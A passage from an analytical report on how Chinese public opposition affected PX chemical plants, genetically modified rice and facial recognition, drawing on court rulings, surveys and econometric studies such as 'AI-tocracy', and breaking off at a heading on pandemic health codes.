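The press described most of these protests as victories. In August 2013 the Economic Observer still described Dalian's project as shelved, although the plant was running. Li, Liu and Joop Koppenjan later compared Xiamen, Dalian and Kunming and found that only Xiamen had moved its plant. They attributed the difference to what higher-level governments and national media wanted, and to what local officials thought they would lose by conceding.

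In an article also titled *Governing Environmental Conflicts in China*, Li, Koppenjan and Verweij (2016) tested these explanations on ten conflicts from 2007 to 2013, using news reports, official documents and 32 interviews. Five conflicts involved PX plants in Xiamen, Dalian, Ningbo, Kunming and Pengzhou, a city in Sichuan where officials prevented a planned protest. The other five involved waste incinerators in Panyu (Guangzhou), Liulitun (Beijing), Tianjingwa (Nanjing), Songjiang (Shanghai) and Wuxi.

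Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, turns each case into a row of yes-or-no answers and looks for combinations that always come with the same result. They counted a decision as changed if officials cancelled or moved the project and as unchanged if it continued. They then asked four questions about each case:

- Did the largest protest have more than 5,000 people?
- Did anyone suffer injury or death?
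- Was the project still in planning or at the start of construction, so that giving it up would be fairly cheap?
- Did central ministries or national media support the project after the protest?

The researchers classified the Xiamen protest as large, using the lower estimate of 8,000 marchers, and as peaceful because nobody was hurt. They classified the project as early-stage because construction had barely begun, and as lacking Beijing's support because the national environmental regulator had advised the city to reconsider. They recorded the decision as changed because officials moved the plant.

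Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, and the ten cases filled only six. The researchers looked for cases that had the same result but differed on a single question, and dropped that question. The incinerators in Panyu, Liulitun, Tianjingwa and Songjiang drew small protests but otherwise had the same answers as Xiamen, and officials moved all four. The size of the protest therefore made no difference among these five cases. Repeating this for the other cases left four combinations, which the researchers call paths.

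| Central support | Stage | Protest | Decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Early | Peaceful, any size | Changed | Xiamen, Panyu, Liulitun, Tianjingwa, Songjiang |
| No | Early | Small, peaceful or violent | Changed | Ningbo, Panyu, Liulitun, Tianjingwa, Songjiang |
| No | Late | Large and violent | Changed | Wuxi |
| Yes | Late | Peaceful, any size | Unchanged | Dalian, Kunming, Pengzhou |

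Wuxi was the only city to abandon a project it had already finished. Its incinerator had been through trial operation when about 10,000 people protested. Some 4,000 riot police later clashed with residents, and officials eventually dismantled the plant.

Officials changed their decision in all seven cases without central support and in none of the three with it. The number of protesters was a poor predictor of the outcome: about 100 people at Tianjingwa got an incinerator moved, while 12,000 in Dalian failed to get a plant moved.

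The evidence for this pattern is limited. All three projects with central support were also at a late stage, so only Wuxi helps to separate the effect of Beijing's wishes from that of the cost of conceding. The researchers also counted silence from Beijing as a lack of support, though they acknowledge that local officials might read it as approval. Beijing was silent in four of the seven cases where officials backed down.

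Li and colleagues recorded Beijing's position after each protest, when it may already have been a reaction to the crowd. In Xiamen, for example, the planning agency's team had defended the plant three months before the march. The study is therefore more useful for describing what usually accompanies a concession than for predicting one.

Kunming is the most doubtful entry. The study counts its project as continued, which is true of the refinery, but if the PX plant was never built, the protesters got most of what they asked for. If Kunming were recoded as a changed decision, it and Pengzhou would have the same four answers but opposite results, and central support would no longer guarantee that a project survived.

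The ten conflicts were also among the most heavily reported of the period, so the share in which officials backed down is weak evidence about protests in general. Li and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for projects other than incinerators and PX plants.

### Did the protests slow the industry?

National capacity grew more than fifteenfold between 2000 and 2020, counting one plant abroad, but it grew very little in the years after the protests.

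| Year | PX capacity, million tonnes a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.7 | Hu |
| 2008 | 3.6 | Hu |
| 2010 | 8.1 | Hu |
| 2013 | 11.1 | Hu |
| 2016 | 13.7 | Hu |
| 2018 | 13.8 | Du |
| 2020 | 26.1, including 1.5 in Brunei | Richardson |
| January 2026 | 45–50 | S&P Global |

The 2020 figure comes from the ICIS analyst John Richardson, and the latest comes from S&P Global's *China's PX import appetite set to rise through 2026 despite upcoming expansions* (2026). A Chinese company owns most of the Brunei plant.

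The march in Xiamen did not visibly slow the growth of China's PX capacity at first. Capacity almost doubled in 2009, mostly because of projects that companies had started earlier. But no new plant opened between January 2011 and October 2012, and from 2013 to 2018 capacity grew by 24 percent while demand grew by more than half. China made 61 percent of the PX it used in 2011 and 43 percent in 2016. South Korean companies built new plants to supply the Chinese market.

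Hu wrote in 2013 that public protests had "severely hampered" expansion, and the timing is consistent with that claim. Hu also gave other causes in the same article, including a shortage of naphtha, the raw material, and the need to build most PX plants alongside large refineries, which take years to finish. Hu wanted the government to speed up approvals, and the protests were a convenient argument for doing so. The protests probably did delay the industry by a few years, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

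Any delay was temporary. In May 2014, weeks after the protests in Maoming, Hu expected PX capacity to reach about 23 million tonnes by the end of 2020. It exceeded that, even without the plant in Brunei. Large new complexes such as Hengli's made up for the plants that cities had abandoned. China still imported 9.6 million tonnes of PX in 2025 because the factories that use it had also expanded.

### The lesson for the public

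After Maoming, an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* argued that public opposition to chemical projects had become "irrational" since protesters won in Xiamen. It urged Maoming's government not to give up the plant for short-term stability, according to Dialogue Earth's *Residents in Maoming protest against PX production*. The fear was that each concession would encourage more protests. Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had thought that giving in quickly in Ningbo made sense for officials who feared that protests would spread, but was "not a sustainable governance model".

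The public had good reason to conclude that only protest works. In Xiamen, an eminent chemist and 105 members of a national body failed to get the plant moved through official channels, but it was moved after thousands marched. In Ningbo, years of complaints about pollution achieved little, but the PX plant was cancelled within a week of the first street protest. Liu and colleagues found that Xiamen's example helped turn Dalian's residents against their own plant, and an expert told them that the failure in Dalian had spilled over into the later protests in Ningbo, Kunming and Pengzhou.

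That is suggestive, but nobody has measured whether people who heard about a concession became more likely to march. Officials were also proposing many new plants in these years, and social media made it easier to gather a crowd. People who had followed events in Dalian might also have learned that a promise can lapse after protesters go home. In Shanghai in June 2015, residents protested against a rumoured PX relocation for ten days despite official denials, and stopped only after the government pledged to halt the relocation.

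To deal with objections earlier, Beijing's planning agency began in August 2012 to require local governments to assess the risk of unrest before it would approve a large project. Protests still broke out in Ningbo two months later, and in 2013 Kunming's officials kept their environmental assessment secret until after two marches. *Governing environmental conflicts* (Li, Koppenjan and Homburg, 2017) concludes that waiting to respond until people protest has high political, economic and environmental costs, and that governments should address people's concerns before a conflict starts. Maoming's officials started early, but they asked people to sign letters of support instead of asking whether they wanted the plant.

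## Genetically modified rice

The people who marched against PX in Xiamen and Dalian lived near a particular plant and could complain to the city government that had approved it. Genetically modified rice isn't tied to one location in this way, and Chinese people who distrusted it mostly argued online, without comparable marches. Yet farmers still cannot legally grow rice that the agriculture ministry certified as safe in 2009, even though the central government has spent billions of dollars on research into modified crops and wants China to lead the world in the technology.

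### The 2009 certificates

Moth caterpillars eat rice plants, and Chinese farmers spray heavily with pesticide to kill them. Scientists at Huazhong Agricultural University in Wuhan, led by Qifa Zhang, developed rice that kills the caterpillars. They added genetic material from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that makes proteins poisonous to these insects. On October 22, 2009, China's Ministry of Agriculture issued safety certificates for two lines of Bt rice, Huahui No. 1 and Bt Shanyou 63. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik et al., 2019) cites studies that found Bt rice needs 80 percent less pesticide than ordinary rice and can yield up to 60 percent more when farmers use no pesticide.

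A safety certificate does not allow anyone to sell the seed. *Initiating the commercialization of genetically modified staple crops in China* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the full approval process. A developer gets the certificate by taking the crop through laboratory work and increasingly large field trials. The crop then needs approval as a variety, which involves further regional trials, and seed companies need licences to produce and sell it.

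Bt rice stalled at variety approval because China's rules at the time provided trials for modified cotton but not for any modified food crop. Lin Yongjun, one of the rice's developers, told the online magazine Sixth Tone, in *China's GMO Rice Gets Approval Abroad, But Not at Home*, that there was "no way for genetically engineered crops to pass cultivation trials". American regulators cleared Huahui No. 1 for import and consumption in January 2018. Nobody could grow the rice in China to export it, so Lin's team had applied for US clearance partly in the hope that Chinese regulators would reconsider.

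Mu and colleagues call the gap in the rules the principal reason some certified crops never reached farmers. But the agriculture ministry writes those rules, and it filled the gap for modified maize and soybeans in 2022, when it wanted those crops on the market. The gap is therefore how officials held the rice back, but it doesn't explain why they did.

### The public quarrel

Many people in China were already worried about their food when the ministry certified the rice. In 2008, milk powder that suppliers had adulterated with melamine killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. The rice certificates then set off rumours on social media, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chinese GMO research outpaces approvals* (2014).

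In 2012 the environmental group Greenpeace drew attention to a trial of golden rice, a different modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A team led by a researcher at Tufts University in the United States had fed it to schoolchildren in Hunan province in 2008 without telling their parents that it was genetically modified. The Chinese authorities dismissed three officials over the trial, and the journal that published the study later retracted it. Nobody showed that the rice had harmed the children, but the trial gave a real example to people who suspected scientists and officials of hiding things.

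The best-known quarrel was between Cui Yongyuan, a famous television host who opposed modified food, and Fang Zhouzi, a science writer who defended it. Cui's documentary about the dangers of modified food reached a wide audience. The quarrel took place in 2013, according to *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out?*, a study of online reactions to food safety issues. By then, the share of people who thought modified food safe had already fallen, from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012. *From Mind to Mouth*, a study of how Chinese people communicate about modified food, attributes this fall to the quarrel, but food scandals are a more plausible cause. Cui may have helped to keep distrust high afterwards.

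Some of the distrust came from people with a commercial interest in opposing modified crops. Heilongjiang, in the far northeast, grows more soybeans than any other province, and its farmers compete with cheap imports of modified soybeans. In June 2013 the province's soybean association published a report linking oil from modified soybeans to cancer. Central state media rejected the claim. *China's GMO Crops Tied Up by Conflicting Interests* (2025), a post on Dim Sums, a blog about Chinese agriculture, describes the association's campaigns as key to turning the public against modified crops.

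### What the surveys measured

*Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* reports two surveys that offered consumers the same four answers on modified food.

| Answer | 2007–08 (1,416 people) | 2010 (1,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Support it | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Follow the government's recommendation | 28.2% | 15.2% |
| Undecided | 23.7% | 34.6% |
| Do not support it | 26.2% | 32.1% |

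The study concludes that most consumers would accept modified food, but that majority includes everyone who did not choose the last answer, even the undecided. The bigger change was in the share of people willing to follow the government's advice (second row), which fell by almost half around the time of the rice certificates, if the two samples are comparable.

People with little confidence in the government were also less accepting of genetically modified food in *The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 1,730 people in 2015 and 2016. About 40 percent of respondents accepted food labeled as modified, compared with nearly 80 percent for food labeled as unmodified. The sample included journalists and local agricultural officials as well as consumers and farmers, so it may not reflect the general public.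 *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) surveyed consumers in every province and found that 11.9 percent viewed such food positively, 41.4 percent neutrally and 46.7 percent negatively.

People can object to modified food in a survey without giving it up, and many of these people were probably already eating it. China imports large amounts of modified soybeans, which factories press into cooking oil, and Zhao and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the public did not know that they usually bought or ate products with modified ingredients. The surveys show widespread distrust, but not how many people would have refused Bt rice in a shop, let alone protested against it.

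### Bold research, cautious rollout

Xi Jinping set out his position in a speech to a rural policy conference in December 2013, and the party published the speech the following September. He said it was normal for people to worry about a new technology. According to the summary in Dim Sums' *Xi Jinping endorses GMO technology* (2014), he said China should be bold in research but careful in commercialisation, and should not let big foreign companies control the market.

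In 2008 the Chinese government started a programme to develop genetically modified crops and animals. It ran until 2020 and received $2.88 billion, more than any previous Chinese agricultural research project. From 2010 to 2013 the agriculture ministry stopped issuing new safety certificates. Mu and colleagues write that it did so to ease public concern and maintain social stability. The programme still produced 415 new lines of rice, maize, wheat and other crops.

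The research continued after the programme ended. The government launched a successor programme in 2022, and People's Daily Online's *Chinese researchers achieve breakthrough in hybrid rice cloning* (2026) reports progress at the China National Rice Research Institute towards hybrid rice that clones itself. Hybrid rice yields well, but farmers have to buy new seed every year because its seeds do not reliably produce plants as good as the parent. Cloned seed could remove that need. Public distrust slowed the move from field trials to farms far more than it slowed laboratory research, and the same can happen with AI.

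Jin and colleagues modelled China's rice market from 2009 to 2019 with and without Bt rice and estimated that the delay cost about $12 billion a year. Almost all of the loss came from lower harvests and higher farming costs. The damage to health and the environment from three common rice pesticides came to only $1.8 million a year. The estimate assumes that 55 percent of production would have switched to Bt rice within about three years, as happened in a trial, and that other countries would have agreed to buy it. It also leaves out consumers who would have refused to eat Bt rice, so it probably overstates the loss.

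### Maize and soybeans go first

In 2016 the ministry published a plan to bring modified crops to market in stages, starting with non-food crops such as cotton, then crops for animal feed and industry such as maize and soybeans, and finally staple foods such as rice. The government's science plan that year aimed to have modified maize and soybeans on the market by 2020.

Heilongjiang province banned genetically modified crops in December 2016, citing a figure that 91.5 percent of its residents objected to them. Dim Sums reports that the province lifted the ban six months later, apparently under pressure from the central government. Small trials of modified maize and soybeans began only in 2021. China's agriculture ministry wrote rules for varieties of both crops in 2022, and in December 2023 it approved 37 maize varieties and 14 soybean varieties, according to Asia Society's *China's Genetically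 Modified Dilemma*.

Even then the rollout was slow. By 2024 farmers had planted modified maize and soybeans on about 1.7 million acres in eight provinces. Even if all of that had been maize, it would have been less than 2 percent of China's maize land. The ministry has kept letting more companies take part, and in November 2025 it gave 30 companies permission to produce modified seed, the third such round since 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *China Issues Third Round of Genetically Engineered Corn Seed Production* (2025). The licences cover maize, soybeans and cotton, but not rice.

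### Rice in 2026

The ministry let the certificates for the two Bt rice lines expire in 2014, then renewed them until the end of 2019. Neither line led to a variety that farmers could legally plant.

Gene-edited rice, a newer kind, has reached the same point. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA, usually without adding genes from another species, and China reviews edited crops under lighter rules. The ministry certified its first gene-edited rice in December 2024. Genetic Literacy Project's *China*, a guide to the country's gene-editing rules updated in April 2026, cites American officials who warn that edited rice and wheat may not reach the market because China has no standards for registering them as varieties. Essentially the same obstacle stopped Bt rice. The ministry stopped publishing new safety certificates in 2025, so it may have certified other rice lines since then without announcing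 it.

Beijing has not scaled back its ambitions. A five-year agricultural plan released in 2026 names gene editing as a core technology for the first time, according to Caixin's *Beijing Backs Gene-Edited Crops in Major High-Tech Farming Push* (2026). Modified rice counts as delayed on the scale of outcomes because no official has cancelled it.

### Why rice waited

Worries about exports explain little of the delay. Some trading partners restrict genetically modified food, and these restrictions may have contributed to the delay in 2009 and 2010, when China exported more rice than it imported. But China has been a net importer since 2011, and by 2017 it was importing 4 million tonnes a year, more than any other country.

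Protecting Chinese seed companies from foreign ones is a better explanation for the delay to modified maize and soybeans, where foreign firms had a strong lead. All the modified maize and soybean seed approved by 2024 came from Chinese breeders, so the delay gave them time to catch up. Protectionism does not explain the delay to Bt rice, which a Chinese university developed. The ministry praised the rice in 2009 for its "independent intellectual property rights", according to ISAAA's *GM Rice in China Gets Biosafety Certificate* (2009). Heilongjiang's interest in selling unmodified soybeans at a premium does not directly explain the delay to rice either, though its campaigns probably made people more suspicious of all modified food.

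Officials also disagreed. The agriculture and science ministries supported modified crops, while the environment ministry was more cautious. Some military strategists described the crops as an American weapon against China. These divisions made it easier to put off a decision, and opponents inside the state could cite public distrust to support their case.

The most direct evidence that public opinion mattered is the pause in safety certificates from 2010 to 2013. Mu and colleagues' explanation for the pause carries some weight because their review comes partly from a food-testing centre under the agriculture ministry, but it also suits that ministry to blame a misinformed public. Scientific American reported in 2014 that China had never gone ahead with planting the rice because it was wary of strong opposition. It also reported that officials had cited "low public acceptance" when they suspended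 approval of a modified soybean for import. That reason is more doubtful because keeping out a foreign soybean also helped Chinese farmers.

The ministry's later approval of modified maize and soybeans suggests that distrust could delay a modified crop but could not stop it. There is no sign that most people had come to like modified food by then, but Beijing wanted the crops more because the livestock industry needed more feed and China depended heavily on imported soybeans. It had less need for modified rice, since it was already buying surplus rice to keep prices from falling, even when it had huge stocks. It could therefore easily keep delaying the crop that people were most likely to object to. Distrust was probably the main reason officials shelved Bt rice after 2009, but they might have gone ahead anyway if China had been short of rice.

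## Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with stored faces, either to confirm a person's identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or to identify a stranger by searching a large collection. Chinese companies are among the world leaders in the technology. By 2019 people in China often had to scan their faces to enter train stations and housing estates, and some local governments had put scanners on the paper dispensers in public toilets to stop theft.

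The Chinese government could delay genetically modified rice without giving up much, but it wanted facial recognition for its police. When people objected to businesses scanning their faces, courts and regulators restricted the practice. In the same years, police forces bought more of the technology after local unrest.

### The wildlife park

In early 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park so that he could take his child there at weekends. Passholders got in with a fingerprint. That October the park texted him that passholders would now have to scan their faces, and that it would turn away anyone who refused. When Guo went to check, he found staff scanning visitors' faces with their phones, according to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*. He asked a friend in a prosecutor's office about a public-interest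 lawsuit, but nothing came of it, so he filed China's first lawsuit over facial recognition himself, suing the park for breach of contract and violating his consumer rights.

In November 2020 a district court ruled that the park had broken its contract by changing the entry rules on its own. It ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan, or $158 (Ma, 2021, *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*). Both sides appealed. On April 9, 2021, a higher court in Hangzhou upheld the ruling and also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints.

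Lawyers disagree about how much Guo won. Lee and Zhou stress in their chapter *FRT Regulation in China* that the higher court treated facial data as more sensitive than most personal information and held the park liable for using it without consent. But the South China Morning Post reported that the court did not examine whether the park could keep refusing entry to people who would not scan their faces. Guo told Sixth Tone that the judges had found he never consented, and so avoided deciding whether the scanning was legitimate. He called an order to delete only his own data "basically a waste of paper". That month a park employee told a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer that annual passes required face scanning, then agreed to register the reporter without it.

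The case mattered more politically. State media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition", and the state broadcaster and the Supreme People's Court chose it as one of ten benchmark cases of 2021. Guo was easy to celebrate because he had challenged a zoo rather than the police.

### Housing estates and shops

Many complaints about face scanning concerned leaks and theft. Online traders sold packages containing a person's details and a video of their face for about 100 yuan. Police in Guangxi arrested an estate agent on suspicion of scanning homeowners' faces to access their accounts on a government property app and steal more than 10 million yuan. In a 2020 survey of over 20,000 people, about a third reported losses or violations of their privacy, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021).

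Several Chinese cities moved to restrict facial recognition before the central government did. In October 2020 Hangzhou published a draft rule that would stop property managers from forcing homeowners to scan their faces or fingerprints to enter shared facilities. A month later Nanjing's authorities ordered property sales offices to remove their facial recognition systems, and in December Tianjin announced rules to protect face data, according to TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020). Hangzhou's rule took effect in March 2022, and Shanghai and Shenzhen also passed rules.

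Some residents have won concessions without a court ruling or a new law. In 2020, Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, objected when the managers of her Beijing housing estate planned to install face scanners at the entrance. The managers relented and offered residents other ways to enter, according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Running Amok in China. The People Are Pushing Back*.

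In March 2021 Chinese state television's annual Consumer Rights' Day show exposed companies whose shop cameras collected customers' facial data without consent, and prosecutors in many places quickly took action. That month prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen began a case against housing estates that had not told residents how they would store and use their facial data.

### The Supreme People's Court's rules

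In July 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation telling courts nationwide how to apply the law in civil cases about facial recognition. The court's vice president, Yang Wanming, acknowledged that the public was "increasingly worried" about the technology, according to IAPP's *China's top court sets limits for private sector facial recognition* (2021).

Under the Supreme People's Court's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021), which came into force on August 1, scanning faces in hotels, shopping malls, banks, stations, airports and similar places infringes a person's rights if it violates laws or regulations. Leaking facial data, hiding the rules for handling it and collecting it without legally required consent are also infringements. If a housing estate accepts only face scans at the gate, a resident can demand another reasonable way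 in. A court can also strike out a standard contract clause that gives a company permanent rights over somebody's facial data.

The interpretation also exempts several uses from liability. China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) lists public health emergencies, urgent protection of life or property, news reporting in the public interest, reasonable use within the scope of a person's consent, and safeguarding public security. Courts and officials can read "public security" broadly.

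A Tianjin resident sued a property company for making face scans the only way into his estate. The first court found no proof that the company had violated his privacy. According to the 2022 appeal judgment, he argued that the dispute was about his personal information, so he did not have to prove that anyone had leaked it. The higher court ordered the company to delete his data and let him in by other means, according to Techlife's *The Warning Significance Of Losing The Case Of "face Washing"*. He gained more than Guo, who did not win the right to enter without a face scan.

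China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It classes facial data as sensitive and requires organisations that rely on consent to ask for it separately. It also applies to government agencies, but lets them collect images in public places to protect public security.

Hotel check-ins are an example of how a local government can get round these protections. China requires hotels to register guests under their real names, and from January 2022 Hunan province required them to use a police system that collects facial data at check-in. Hotels there could turn away guests who refused the scan. The Personal Information Protection Law does not require consent where an organisation is fulfilling a legal duty, and Lee and Zhou point out that local governments can easily describe these scans as such a duty.

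### The 2025 measures

In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued their own national rules on facial recognition, which took effect on June 1. An official at the Cyberspace Administration linked the rules to "significant public attention" to the security of facial data, according to Wang (2025) in *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*.

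The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) contain these main rules.

| Subject | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Organisations may not make a face scan the only option if another method would do the job. | Other national regulations can override this. |
| Pressure | Nobody may mislead, defraud or coerce people into a face scan by citing business needs or better service. | None listed |
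| Public places | Cameras must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. | None listed |
| Private areas | Nobody may install scanners in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets. | None listed |
| Storage | Facial data must stay on the device that collected it. | The person's separate consent, or another law |
| Large collections | Anyone holding the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the regulator within 30 working days. | None listed |

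The measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms, so companies can develop facial recognition under looser rules than a shop must follow to use it. The government is thus restraining deployment while protecting development. The regulator also softened some of its proposals after the first draft, in August 2023. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) attributes the changes partly to a wish to avoid excessive restraints on the technology.

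The measures set no fines, so enforcement depends on other laws. On May 30, 2025, the regulator published instructions for registering large collections of facial data, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). That was a step forward, but the record of earlier rules gives reason to doubt enforcement. In spring 2025, nearly four years after the Supreme People's Court ruled on facial recognition in housing estates, the *People's Daily* reported that people still worried about estates that opened their gates only to face scans and about traders who sold facial data for half a yuan per face.

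### What people told researchers

Chinese people have generally been more accepting of facial recognition than people in Western countries. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people online in China, Germany, Britain and the United States for *Between security and convenience*. They ran the survey in August and September 2019, just before Guo sued the park. About 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted the technology, compared with 47 percent of Americans and 38 percent of Germans, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*. People in all four countries mostly associated facial recognition with convenience and security rather than surveillance.

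Kostka and colleagues also cite the World Values Survey, in which 43 percent of Chinese participants definitely favoured letting the state monitor public places by video. The figure was 35 percent in Britain, 26 percent in Germany and 23 percent in the United States.

But many people who accept the technology still want a choice about using it. In another survey, of 6,100 Chinese citizens, 75 percent wanted the option of traditional identification instead of face scans, and 83 percent wanted more control over their data. The rules on housing estates gave people roughly what they wanted. Other studies found that Chinese citizens trust the central government more than private companies to run surveillance technology. An American survey found a similar gap, with 56 percent trusting the police to use facial recognition responsibly and only 36 percent trusting companies.

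Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the state, and Kostka and colleagues suggest people under authoritarian rule may know less about the risks or feel powerless to oppose them. The samples also included only internet users. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) argues that such studies overlooked a small but significant group who distrust digital technologies, in China as well as in the three Western countries. The surveys probably overstate support for police cameras, but they give little reason to think most people were as angry about police cameras as about those used by shops and property managers.

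### Unrest and police purchases

Police demand for facial recognition grew with protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and whether the companies that sold it became more innovative.

They took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to pick out events from news reports around the world, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for ones with any of 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 from police forces and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

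The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

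A prefecture with about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, when the average was 1.7. That is a large increase, but 18 extra episodes is also a lot, since the average prefecture had 2.4 per quarter.

#### Using the weather

This comparison cannot rule out that something else caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for instance, might have more land disputes and more money for its police. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance.

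Suppose people in two cities are equally angry on the same day, but a thunderstorm prevents a protest in one of them. Only the other city has a protest, and the reason is the weather, which is unrelated to police budgets. If police in that city then buy more facial recognition technology than police in the stormy city, the protest is the most likely cause.

The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 kinds of daily weather data that best predicted unrest, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then measured how police purchases responded to the predicted unrest alone. The effect was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect in the simple comparison. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, so police were probably not just buying equipment after storms.

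The larger estimate deserves some caution because the published figures come from a single random division of the data. When the researchers tried 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. Unrest does seem to have led to more purchases, but the effect was probably closer to the estimate from the simple comparison than to the headline estimate based on weather.

#### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

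Police bought facial recognition where protests were common, so comparing protest levels between places with more and less of the technology would not show whether it reduced unrest. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where police already owned more facial recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The effect fell by at least half where police had also bought more cameras, although cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result does not simply reflect local governments' liking for new technology.

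This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases because, unlike the weather, the amount of technology each police force owned was not a matter of chance. Forces that bought a lot of it may also have detained more organisers or recruited more informants. The researchers checked police hiring, past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none of these explained the result. The result is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the test, but more clearly significant in two of the other three. Martin Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that it suggests the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". That is a fair reading as long as it is not taken as proof.

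#### What happened to the companies

Companies also gained from the contracts. After winning a first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in a prefecture with similar unrest, came from another part of government.

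Police contracts in calmer places increased commercial software by about as much, or slightly less. The benefit therefore seems to come from working for the police, which gives a company money and large amounts of data, rather than from unrest itself.

Beraja and colleagues call this "frontier innovation", meaning new products that use an advanced technology, and acknowledge that most are small inventions. They found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. They could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI, so their results offer little evidence about the training of the most capable general models.

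#### The limits of the data

The record of unrest is the weakest part of the study. The Chinese state controls the media, and GDELT, the news database used in the study, misses any protest that nobody reports. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. But Freedom House logged 3,704 protests and other acts of dissent in 2024, while GDELT yielded 9,267 events over seven years, only about a quarter of them protests. Missing events would normally make the link between unrest and purchases look weaker than it is. They could exaggerate it only if news coverage improved in the same places and at the same times as police budgets grew.

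The study's contract data end in 2019, before the first ruling in Guo's case and before all the national rules on facial data, so the study cannot show whether those rules later slowed police purchases. There is some evidence that the purchases continued. Lee and Zhou cite a 2022 *New York Times* investigation of more than 100,000 government bidding documents, which found that one project in Fujian province could leave police storing 2.5 billion facial images at any time. Beraja's team has since written a paper on the extent of China's exports of the technology.

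Beraja and colleagues argue that AI helps keep China politically stable and that repression helps its AI industry, but they do not claim that either is the main cause.

### Why the rules stopped short of the police

Companies and the police faced somewhat different kinds of public anger. People complained about face scanning by zoos, shops and property managers, and officials restricted those businesses. The unrest in *AI-tocracy* could be about any issue, so villagers angry about their land could prompt a police force to buy facial recognition even if none of them had ever objected to a camera. On the scale of outcomes, commercial face scanning counts as redesigned and police use as expanded.

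Some people did object to official use, but Lao Dongyan's experience shows that this was much harder than opposing a property company, as Lao had done at the housing estate. In 2019 Beijing's subway authority announced plans to use facial recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Lao argued that the authority had no power to decide this without a public hearing, and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal. Lao had no law on facial recognition to cite, and Weibo later suspended Lao's account. The authority delayed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced it in several stations as a voluntary express lane, which the city linked to its pandemic health records. Lee and Zhou treat this as a defeat, but it was only a partial one because passengers could still refuse. The pandemic may explain the delay as well as the criticism does.

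The state gave up very little by restricting companies, because a zoo can go back to fingerprints and a property manager can hand out cards. Ending police use would have been a much greater loss, because facial recognition helps officials enforce real-name registration and run the surveillance system they have spent years building. Lee and Zhou also attribute the difference in treatment to an official view that the state grants rights, so public security outranks privacy. The law reflects these priorities, since a company that misuses facial data can face lawsuits and regulatory penalties, while a government agency faces only administrative discipline from other officials.

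Both responses also suit officials whose superiors judge them on stability, because letting residents use a key card settles a common grievance and cameras help police identify people who protest about something else. The police also had influence over these rules, since their ministry issued the 2025 measures jointly with the internet regulator.

Guo wanted the judges to declare the park's face scanning illegal in itself. Lee and Zhou suspect this was more than a Chinese court could grant, because the state was using the same technology almost everywhere.

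## Pandemic health codes in China and Russia

China's rules on facial recognition restricted companies but barely affected the police. Health codes, the phone apps used to control who could move around during the COVID-19 pandemic, were the government's own tool, so people directed their anger about them at the state. Officials still gave way several times. In 2020, two Chinese cities dropped plans to extend the codes, and in December 2022 the central government stopped requiring them almost everywhere. In Russia, a national health-pass bill never became law.

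### How the codes worked

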